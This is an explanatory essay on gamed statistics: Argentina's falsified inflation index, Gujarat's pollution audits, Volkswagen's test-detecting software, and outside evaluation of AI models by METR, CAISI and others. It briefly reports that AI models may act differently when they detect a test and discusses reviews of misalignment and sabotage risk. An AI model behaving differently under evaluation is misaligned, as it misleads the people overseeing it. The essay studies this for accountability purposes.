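Detecting diffuse gaming requires an indicator that the people raising the other scores don't control. For example, a government that wants to exaggerate economic growth can adjust its figures for production, investment and spending so that they agree with one another, and checking them against each other won't reveal the exaggeration. But the reported growth can also be compared with satellite measurements of the country's light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows.

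*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compares how much reported economic growth accompanies a given increase in night-time light in democracies and autocracies. Suppose that 10% more light goes with 3% more reported output in democracies and 4% in autocracies. Either autocracies produce more for the same light, or they overstate their growth. Martínez estimated that they overstate annual growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

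Martínez found that differences between the two groups' economies did not explain the result, as they might if autocracies grew through industries that need little outdoor lighting. The discrepancy was also larger when governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate or faced weaker checks, which fits manipulation better than an unusual mix of industries. But light is a noisy measure of output, so the method is much better at finding an average bias across many countries than at proving that one government lied in one year.

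An AI version of Martínez's study would need a measure of useful work that developers have little reason to target, such as how often maintainers of ordinary software projects keep the code a model writes. Researchers could then test whether developers who stand to gain more from a high score show larger index gains for the same improvement on that measure. They would have far less data than Martínez, who had some 180 countries over two decades, because only a few companies build leading models.

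## What did Argentina's false inflation figures show about independent checks?

Independent economists in Argentina caught their government falsifying its inflation figures, whereas satellite data can rarely prove that a particular government lied. From February 2007 until the end of 2015, Argentina's official figures were far below independent measurements. People noticed within weeks, but the official figures became reliable again only in 2016, after an election had replaced the government.

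### How the government took over the index

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services, each weighted by its share of household spending. Inflation is the rate at which the index rises. Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, compiles its index from prices in a sample of shops. Inflation reached 12.3% in 2005, and in 2006 the government responded with price controls and boycotts of some retailers.

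The government also pressed INDEC's staff to change their methods, according to *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016). It wanted to know which shops were in the sample. It asked for automatic substitutions that would give less weight to items whose prices were rising quickly. It also wanted INDEC to use the official prices of price-controlled goods, even if the sampled shops didn't have them for sale.

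The list of shops needs protection for the same reason as the questions in a private test. A government that knows the list can press those few shops to hold their prices down, and the index will fall while prices elsewhere keep rising. Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, wanted the protected data. According to an allegation that the newspaper La Voz reported when his trial opened, he ordered Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the index, to name the shops so that he could visit them, and replaced her when she refused.

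The government suspended Bevacqua in January 2007, dismissed her in February and gave her job to Beatriz Paglieri, Moreno's assistant. Official monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. INDEC stopped publishing several of the detailed series behind the index and announced changes of method but never disclosed what they were. In September it altered Mendoza province's inflation rate before publishing it, and in May 2008 it dropped a national index that used data from seven provinces.

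The government was the most obvious beneficiary of a low figure, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with official inflation. Analysts named this as a motive, according to Reuters' *Inflation index hits 3.7 percent increase in just one month* (2014). But the government's own pension funds held most of those bonds, so much of what it saved was money those funds lost. Investors also demanded more interest on new loans once they distrusted the index. In 2008 the government paid 15% on debt it sold to Venezuela.

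Low inflation estimates in the budget also helped the government avoid sharing surplus tax revenue with the provinces. The economist Alberto Cavallo doubts that either motive explains much. In *Online and official price indexes* (2013), he suggests that the government probably meant to hide what it thought was a temporary rise in inflation, and then found it harder each year to admit the lie.

### Building a second index from supermarket websites

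INDEC's employees publicly disclosed the interference soon after it happened. People then knew the official inflation rate was wrong, but they still needed an accurate one. Cavallo, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated it from online prices. Between October 2007 and March 2011, software visited supermarket websites in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela every day and recorded the price of every product for sale, on average almost 21,000 per retailer. The government couldn't interfere with the collection because the software worked remotely.

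To turn the prices into an index, Cavallo first took each product's price today divided by its price yesterday. He then calculated the geometric mean of these ratios within each category, such as milk:

$$R_t = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{i,t}}{p_{i,t-1}}\right)^{1/n},$$

where p is a product's price and n is the number of products in the category. Multiplying all the daily values of R since the start gives an index I for the category. The last step averages the categories, using the official weights w:

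$$S_t = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, I_{j,t}}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a shop sells two kinds of milk, and the price of one rises 10% while the other stays the same. The geometric mean of the two price changes is √(1.10 × 1.00) = 1.049, so milk has risen by 4.9%. If the price of bread is unchanged and bread has a weight of 3 to milk's 2, the combined index rises by about 2%. If one milk price had doubled and the other had halved, the geometric mean would have shown no change.

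A product that disappears from the website stops affecting the index, and a new one counts from its second day. The index uses official category weights, so different assumptions about household spending can't explain a disagreement with INDEC. It covers only food, drinks and household products, which make up 49% of the Argentine consumer price index by weight, so Cavallo compared it with the same parts of the official index.

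An index based on one supermarket's website could be misleading, because online prices may differ from shop prices and one chain may not be typical of a country. Cavallo therefore tried the method in countries where he had no reason to expect a large gap between online and official inflation. In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00% online and 3.19% in the official figures. In Venezuela, where he had to leave out the weights because the products couldn't be sorted into official categories, it was 27.43% online and 29.38% in the official figures. The online indices for Colombia and Brazil also followed the official trends, though the timing matched less closely in Brazil, where the retailer had only 15% of the market. GSM1k was checked in a similar way, by running models older than GSM8K on both sets of problems.

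In Argentina, the online index showed average annual inflation of 20.14%, compared with 8.38% in the official figures. Over three and a half years, the online index more than doubled, while the official index rose by 35%.

### Ruling out an innocent explanation

Cavallo then tested whether something other than falsification could explain the gap. He built an index from a second Argentine supermarket, a small online-only shop for wealthier customers, and again found inflation well above the official rate. INDEC might also have been recording mainly price-controlled goods, so he built an index from 597 products that had been controlled at some point. Their average inflation was close to that of the other online indices, because each control lasted only a few weeks and prices rose faster when it ended.

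The methods might also have differed in some way that mattered only in Argentina. To check this, Cavallo used 45 carefully matched goods to copy INDEC's basic food basket, whose contents are well documented. By March 2011 the basket's cost had risen by 91% online and 31% in the official figures. When farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and caused severe food shortages, the online cost jumped and later came back down, while the official cost hardly changed.

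Both series showed inflation falling in early 2009 and rising in early 2010, and their monthly rates were more closely correlated in Argentina than in any of the other countries. Someone who checked only whether the official index moved with an independent one would have found nothing wrong. Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking one third of each day's online inflation, though the two average rates imply a ratio nearer 0.42. He inferred that somebody had changed the final totals, which few people at INDEC handled, rather than the thousands of individual prices. That would be the easiest method, but the price data can't show who changed what.

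Other unofficial indices also put inflation above INDEC's rate, by about 10 percentage points. One came from a think tank led by Bevacqua, which collected prices in Buenos Aires by INDEC's old method. Another combined official figures from nine provinces, weighted to track the national index as closely as possible before 2007. Bevacqua's index may not have been fully independent, because it may for a time have used data from PriceStats, a company connected with Cavallo's project at MIT. The provincial figures are especially useful because government statisticians had collected them separately.

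### Poverty and growth

The false price figures also distorted other statistics. INDEC counted people as extremely poor if their income would not buy the basic food basket, so understating the basket's cost lowered the number of people counted as poor. Cavallo replaced the official cost with one based on online prices and kept INDEC's own income survey. This raised the estimate of extreme poverty for early 2011 from 2.5% of the population to 6.69%, and the estimate of poverty in the broader sense from 9.9% to 25.9%.

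Economists calculate real growth by removing price increases from the growth in the money value of output. If that value rises by 30% and prices rise by 10%, real growth is about 18%, but if prices rise by 25%, it is 4%. Using the online index, Cavallo estimated real growth of 0.5% in the year to March 2011, when the official figure was about 10%. The estimate is rough because supermarket prices are a poor guide to the cost of a factory or a bridge.

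The government could not make all its figures consistent. The consumer price index had moved closely with the GDP deflator, the price measure used to calculate growth, until 2007, when the deflator began to rise considerably faster. If the deflator had risen as slowly as the consumer index, official growth would have been implausibly high for several years, and few people outside economics follow the deflator anyway. Anyone who compared the two series could therefore see that something had changed in 2007. Cavallo and colleagues add that the government also falsified its output figures, partly to avoid payments on a bond that were due only if growth was high enough. It therefore had reasons to want growth to look both higher and lower, much as an AI developer may want one score for customers and another for regulators.

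### Fines and a congressional index

At first the government dismissed rival estimates as coming from small, unrepresentative samples. In February 2011 it ordered private consultancies to reveal their methods, which INDEC examined. One economist linked the pressure to that October's election (Reuters, in Stabroek News, 2011). In March, the government fined two firms, Finsoport and Estudio Bein, about $120,000 each under a law on deceptive commercial practices (*Argentina fines economists over price data*, Business Recorder, 2011).

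More fines followed. In August, the American Statistical Association (2011) asked a United Nations official to intervene and attached a list of about a dozen targets. It blacked out the names in the public version because several of the targets feared further harassment. By September, the government was threatening economists with criminal prosecution, and a judge had ordered leading newspapers to hand over information about the consultancies, according to the news agency MercoPress (2011).

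To get around this, the economists began passing their estimates in May 2011 to opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution and published the average each month. Readers lost the separate figures and the explanations behind them, but they still had an alternative to the official figure. The consultancies also won in court, although slowly. Marval's *Federal Court of Appeals Quashes Fines on Consultancies for Private Inflation Estimates* (2013) reports that four of the appeals court's five chambers had overturned fines by May 2013. The Supreme Court dismissed three of the government's appeals that October, according to Marval's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari Review of Rulings That Revoked Fines* (2013).

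The government couldn't stop PriceStats from reading supermarket websites, but it could influence the prices listed there. In February 2013 it greatly extended its price controls, choosing goods with a large weight in the official basket and retailers with large market shares. PriceStats collected its prices mostly from such retailers, and its measure of annual inflation fell from 25.8% in January to 17.7% in May. Some of this fall was a real but temporary benefit to shoppers. It also shows that a government can distort an independent indicator that samples the same places as the official one.

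### How households read the official number

People in Argentina mostly worked out the inflation rate for themselves. By the end of 2007, surveys showed them expecting inflation of up to 30%, while official inflation was below 9.7%. Over the following years, their expectations stayed close to the unofficial indices.

They might have ignored the official rate altogether or corrected it for the bias they suspected. Cavallo and colleagues wrote down what a rational reader would do:

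$$\text{new estimate} = (1-a-c)\times\text{old estimate} + a\times\text{unofficial rate} + c\times(\text{official rate} - \text{bias}),$$

where a and c are larger the more precise the reader thinks each source is. If official inflation is usually 10 points too low, the bias is −10, and an official 10% counts as 20%.

To test this, the researchers ran an experiment with 3,138 people in an online opinion survey in December 2012. Some people received no information. The others read that annual inflation was about 10%, 20% or 30% according to either an official or an unofficial indicator, with both the number and the source chosen at random. Everyone then estimated inflation over the past year. The table gives the average estimates. People who received no information gave an average estimate of 28.3%.

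| Rate people were shown | Average estimate, official source | Average estimate, unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

An official figure of 10% had almost the same effect as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% had almost the same effect as an unofficial 30%. People were adding about 10 points to the official number, roughly the true size of the bias. The middle column would have been flat if they had ignored official figures, and the two columns would have matched if they had trusted both sources equally.

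In a published comment, the economist Stefan Nagel objected that only the 10% figure was the consumer price index. The 20% was the GDP deflator and the 30% was wage growth, which the researchers didn't explain in the question. They had used real official statistics to avoid lying to people. Their interpretation works only if people assumed that every official number was the consumer index, as most of them probably did. The sample was also unusual. About 61% of respondents had completed higher education, compared with 16% of the population, and 24% had voted for the president in 2011, compared with 54%. The researchers reported similar results after reweighting the answers to match the population. In similar experiments, they had found that only about half of the reaction to a number was real learning, so the size of the effects is less certain than the pattern.

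People could correct for the bias in Argentina's official figures because it stayed near 10 points for years and newspapers kept reporting rival estimates. Correcting AI benchmark scores is harder because the amount by which scores are inflated can differ between developers, and nobody publishes a running estimate of it.

Mentally correcting a false figure doesn't help when a rule or contract uses the official number directly. Bondholders received payments based on the false index whatever they believed, and INDEC continued to undercount the poor. The government seems to have used more realistic figures when that suited it. In both 2011 and 2012 it raised the minimum wage by about 25%, which fits Cavallo's estimates far better than the official figures.

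### Why correction took until 2016

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply accurate data. It found Argentina in breach of this duty in July 2011, more than four years after the takeover of INDEC, and issued a formal statement of concern in September 2012, according to an IMF (2016) press release. On 1 February 2013 the IMF (2013) censured Argentina and gave it until 29 September to correct its figures for prices and output. Argentina's economy minister attacked the IMF the next day but promised a new national index, according to MercoPress' *Argentina lashes back at the IMF but announces new CPI* (2013). In December the IMF (2013) noted that Argentina had still not adopted the required measures.

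The new index appeared in February 2014 and put inflation for January at 3.7%. Cavallo and colleagues describe it as close to unofficial estimates at first, but the median estimate in a Reuters poll of six analysts was 5.6%. For March, MercoPress (2014) gives 2.6% for the official index and 3.3% for the one published through Congress. This was still an improvement, because the old index had often been less than half of private estimates. One analyst told Reuters that the government wanted to regain international confidence because it was running out of foreign currency. In April the government stopped publishing the official poverty rate.

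Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and chose Jorge Todesca to run INDEC. Todesca described the office as "scorched earth" and suspended the price index. Bevacqua returned as technical director, estimated that a new index would take eight months, and lost her job again in February. The IMF lifted its censure on 9 November 2016.

An outsider was publishing a credible daily alternative about a year after the falsification began, but the official index took more than nine years to repair. More evidence would probably not have made much difference, because only the government had the power to replace the official figure, and it didn't want to. INDEC's staff, the provinces and private economists already had good figures. The IMF's threats had some effect when the government needed to borrow. A benchmark can likewise stay in use after outsiders have shown that it is misleading, if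 the people who benefit from the score also decide which score to advertise.

The courts took even longer, convicting Moreno and Paglieri in August 2024 (MercoPress, 2024) and upholding the convictions on appeal in May 2025. Moreno received a three-year suspended sentence and a six-year ban from public office. According to La Voz, the judges found that between Easter 2006 and January 2007 he had pressed INDEC officials for secret data and for changes to the index. They upheld his conviction for abuse of authority and the destruction of public records, but rejected the prosecution's request to add falsification of public documents.

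### The postponed basket of 2026

INDEC's methods became controversial again on 2 February 2026, when its director, Marco Lavagna, resigned. On 10 February, the office had been due to publish its first inflation figure using weights from a 2017–18 household survey instead of the existing weights from 2004. The current basket contains fax machines and video rentals but no streaming services, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief’s departure* (2026).

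Within hours, the economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the new index until inflation had come down for good, without setting a date. He argued that if inflation fell after the change, people might credit the new method and not the government's policies, and that the change would make little difference anyway, according to Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*. Critics suspected that the government feared a higher figure. It had won office promising to end inflation, and its 2026 budget assumed a rate of 10.1%, as MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026) notes. A union representative at INDEC said the episode felt like a repeat of 2007.

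The postponed weights would raise the share of public services such as electricity, gas and water from 9.4% to 14.5%, and the government has been increasing their prices quickly. In October 2026, electricity and gas rose by 6.4% and the whole index by 2.2%. If all public services rose by 6.4%, everything else would have risen by about 1.8%. Moving 5.1 percentage points of weight to public services would then add 0.051 × (6.4 − 1.8), or about 0.2 points, bringing October's inflation to about 2.4%. A more detailed calculation by the consultancy Equilibra also gives 2.4%, according to Perfil's *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2%* (2026). For January to October, Equilibra estimates inflation of 28.1% with the postponed weights, compared with the official 26.3%.

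This discrepancy is much smaller than the earlier one. Equilibra's figures imply a price level 1.4% above the official one after ten months. Another consultancy, Qualy, put cumulative inflation since December 2023 at 344.3% using the postponed method, as reported in El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*. That is 15.5 percentage points above the official figure, but it makes prices only about 3.6% higher. In March 2011, after three and a half years, Cavallo's index was almost 50% above the official one. An economist quoted by Perfil points out that the new weights would lower the figure in some months.

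Delaying new index weights is a smaller problem than falsifying the figures, and a different kind of problem. After 2007, INDEC hid its changes of method and withheld detailed series, so outsiders had to collect prices themselves to find the true inflation rate. In 2026, the old and new weights are both known, so a consultancy can recalculate the index. Old weights are also a recognised flaw that would exist under an honest government.

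Caputo's condition is still a problem because it makes the choice of method depend on the result. If the government changes the basket only once inflation is low, the old weights stay in use for as long as the new ones might embarrass it. INDEC could easily address his worry about confusing the public by publishing both indices side by side for a year and linking them. Lavagna had announced the date of the change in advance, which would have kept anyone from timing it to suit the figures, but INDEC lacked the independence to keep to that date.

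## Does measurement by third parties remove the bias?

An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. Independence depends on who pays for the measurement, who picks the evaluator, who controls access to the thing being measured, who can block or edit the results, and whether anyone checks the evaluator's work. The consultancies that tracked Argentina's inflation took no money from the government, but for a time they could publish only through members of Congress.

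In most kinds of audit, the company being audited picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to report what the client would like. The best evidence on whether different arrangements make auditors more truthful comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to commission a yearly audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these firms. As safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors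 were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants subject to the private-auditor rule in two industrial regions, randomly assigned about half to the new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the rest in the old one.

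In the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

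In the working-paper version, Duflo and colleagues explain why they changed auditor assignment, fees and back-checks together. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Checking even one reading in five makes repeated falsification risky. An auditor who falsifies readings at ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a return visit, has only an 11% chance of escaping every check.

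Near the end of the second year, the colleges made back-checks in both groups, so the researchers could compare them.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

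"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, but the back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Choosing an evaluator with a good reputation is therefore a poor substitute for arranging the evaluation well.

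### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, but the 0.05 difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network to which the economists belong, combines the two into a 28% reduction in "air and water pollutants". A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also account for much of the overall difference, which shrinks from 0.21 to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped.

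The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. More truthful reports reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator punished those plants hardest. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% where the excess was under half the limit.

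The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus may have mattered, but the researchers didn't assign it at random.

Plants and auditors also had only two years to find a way around the new rules. According to the research funder 3ie, the regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and cited the study in a revised version dated January 2015. J-PAL reports that software has assigned auditors to plants at random since March 2015, but its account includes no later comparison of audits with back-checks. The experiment is good evidence that the new system worked at first, but it provides little evidence about how long the improvement lasted.

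Plants in both groups knew the dates of their audits, so they could turn on their pollution controls just for the day. An honest auditor would then have accurately measured emissions that weren't typical of the plant. Volkswagen similarly programmed its cars to reduce emissions during tests.

### A car that recognised its test

Even a fully independent regulator could get the wrong answer from the official emissions test on some Volkswagen diesel cars. In the laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road, where the US Environmental Protection Agency later said the cars emitted nitrogen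 oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The council expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In May 2014, Gregory Thompson, Daniel Carder and their colleagues reported emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit for a Volkswagen Jetta and 5 to 20 times the limit for a Passat, although both cars had passed laboratory tests. A BMW driven on similar roads mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment was not at fault.

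Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but the recall helped little. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation. The deception had lasted about seven years, including 16 months after the road results came out. The university team could test the cars without Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can rent or borrow a car, but it could not make the company explain the results, whereas the regulators could.

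AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges in its own assessment.

### How carmakers responded to Europe's new tests

The European Union had been preparing a road test before the scandal. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass a road test, with emissions measured by portable equipment, as well as a new laboratory test. Traffic and routes vary, so software can't easily recognise a road test from a fixed pattern of speeds. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test, and later reduced this to 1.43 and then 1.1.

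European manufacturers could choose which country's authority would approve a car, and they paid the testing companies. A law that has applied since September 2020 leaves approval to national authorities but adds checks similar to Gujarat's back-checks. Each country must test cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 newly registered, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

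Some carmakers gamed the new laboratory test within a year by making their cars' emissions look higher. The EU planned to set its 2025 carbon dioxide targets 15% below the level measured under the new test in 2021, so a higher starting point would make them easier to meet. In July 2018, the Commission reported that manufacturers were declaring values on average 4.5%, and in some cases up to 13%, above those measured in their own tests. It also found signs that some had run tests with a drained battery or with the fuel-saving stop-start system switched off.

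If a manufacturer's true starting point is 100, a 15% cut means reaching 85. If it declares 104.5, it only has to reach 88.8, so the exaggeration removes about a quarter of the required cut. The EU responded by basing the starting point on measured values instead of declared ones. AI developers could have a similar reason to understate a model's score if a rule depended on how much the next model improved.

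New cars now also record their own fuel consumption. In 2024, the Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide in use than in the official test, and plug-in hybrids about 3.5 times as much. The gap for hybrids may not be due to cheating, because many owners charge them much less often than the test assumes. But the on-board data reveals the error whatever its cause, without a tester having to visit the car.

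### Who evaluates AI models

The table compares seven outside evaluators as of late 2026.

| Evaluator | Who pays | How it gets access | Who can hold back results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Public models; developers' voluntary cooperation | The institute, within its agreements with developers |
| CAISI | US government | Open-weight and public models; voluntary agreements | The agency, within its agreements with developers |
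| METR | Mainly donors | Public models; developers' consent for internal information | The developer can require redactions |
| Epoch AI | Grants and commissions, some from AI companies | Mostly public models | Epoch AI, unless a client owns the material |
| Artificial Analysis | Business customers, including AI companies | Mostly public models | The company |
| MLCommons | Its members, including AI companies | Public models; developers' consent for private tests | The consortium |
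| AVERI | Mainly donors | Developers' consent | Depends on the agreement |

A government-funded evaluator doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but the government can still influence it. CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models matter for trade policy, in which its parent department has a stake. There is no sign that this has altered a score, but being a public body didn't keep Argentina's statistics office from understating inflation.

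Anyone can test a public model, so a developer can't pick a lenient evaluator for it and suppress the others. But a developer can choose who examines its internal information. Anthropic itself chose METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants its evaluators to hold no equity in it, among other conditions, but it still decides who meets them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign at random in 2009, whereas few organisations have the skills to examine a leading AI company, so a random draw would have few candidates.

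Nobody routinely repeats a random sample of the evaluators' tests, so the table has no column for who checks them. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute documents its methods and drafts the form of its report before it gets the model. This partly makes up for the missing checks, because it leaves the institute less room to choose a flattering or alarming analysis afterwards.

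A developer could recognise a well-known tester's account and give it a better version of the model than customers get, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a test. To guard against this, the founders of Artificial Analysis say they buy access through accounts that developers can't connect with them and compare the results.

### Why outside scores differ from developers' scores

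In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025, it got about 10%. With a few hundred problems, chance can't explain a gap of 15 points. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation or better scaffolding. The two also used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch AI, and OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 than the one it released. OpenAI's original chart included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, from a run with less computation. Both figures may have been correct, but customers could buy only the version Epoch AI tested.

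The model a third party tests can also differ from the one released. In April 2025, Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, based on an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at 32nd.

For its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI ran competing models in the same setup. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 54.8%, below the 66.0% that DeepSeek had reported using its own scaffolding. Claude Opus 4 scored 66.7%, below the 72.5% that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's lead was 11.9 points in CAISI's tests, compared with 6.5 in the developers' own figures.

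None of this shows that DeepSeek inflated its score. Its model may have lost more because CAISI's scaffolding suited it less well than DeepSeek's own. A shared setup stops developers from choosing conditions that favour their own models, but the tester's choice of conditions can still favour one model by accident. Publishing both scores with their setups is more informative than treating the lower one as correct.

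### Can developers draw out more than outsiders?

Developers often have good reasons to think that an outside score is too low. They know which instructions work best, they have more time, and they can give the model tools designed for it. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. Weak elicitation is especially dangerous when a test is meant to detect whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because a determined criminal may work harder at elicitation than the tester did.

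The AI Security Institute accepts this point about its own work. It said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated person could. It asks developers for a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, a way to train the model further, and regular discussions with the staff who know it best. Its standard tests take one to two weeks and its most thorough tests take several weeks, which is hard to fit in before a launch. It therefore didn't think outside tests could certify a model as safe.

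But developers don't always find the best method first. In 2024, GPT-4o by itself solved 5% of the semi-private ARC-AGI tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, working outside OpenAI, built a system that solved 43% by having the same model write thousands of programs for each puzzle and keeping the most promising. Outsiders with different ideas can raise the estimate of a model's ability as well as lower it.

Better elicitation also makes it easier to overfit, so the institute develops its methods on one set of tasks and scores the model on another. Developers could give an outsider their best methods to use on fresh tasks, which would combine the developer's knowledge of the model with the outsider's choice of questions. But a company that would prefer a low score on a dangerous ability has no reason to share them.

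### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Some questions about a model can't be settled by testing it from outside. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a March review, METR (2026) separated the public evidence, which included its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete, from what Anthropic had supplied privately. An outsider can produce the first kind without the company's help, but information about training, internal incidents and how well the company monitors its own models has to come from the company.

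Even a capability test can depend on the developer's word. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a list of questions meant to rule out reasons the results might be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident in its own measurements.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) to "low" from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The headline refers to another disclosure in the same report, about internal chats without the usual safeguards. A tester with access only to the public service could hardly have discovered those chats.

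Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of the misalignment rating in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A conclusion based on the models' limited capabilities becomes less reliable with every stronger model, even if the company's safety work stays the same.

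METR based this review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However carefully someone read the public version, they would have been too optimistic. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers can't know whether a harsher review would have appeared.

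On 15 October, Anthropic announced new terms, under which it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its findings. The company can still require redactions of some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

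METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

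The wider access did allow METR to disagree clearly with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had reason to expect public disagreement, because METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, had concluded that the company's argument didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

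Readers who can't see an evaluator's evidence have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR doesn't deserve that trust. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR's critical reviews are evidence against the charge that it reports whatever its friends would like. But they don't answer the objection about authority, because METR can criticise Anthropic only on information that Anthropic agrees to provide.

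Better access also wouldn't solve the problem of how to measure risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney and calculate each auditor's error. Nobody can yet check a judgement that misalignment risk is low this way, so nobody can pay evaluators according to their accuracy. Back-checks would be much easier to introduce for benchmark scores, because a second tester can run the same questions on the same model.

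### What the law requires

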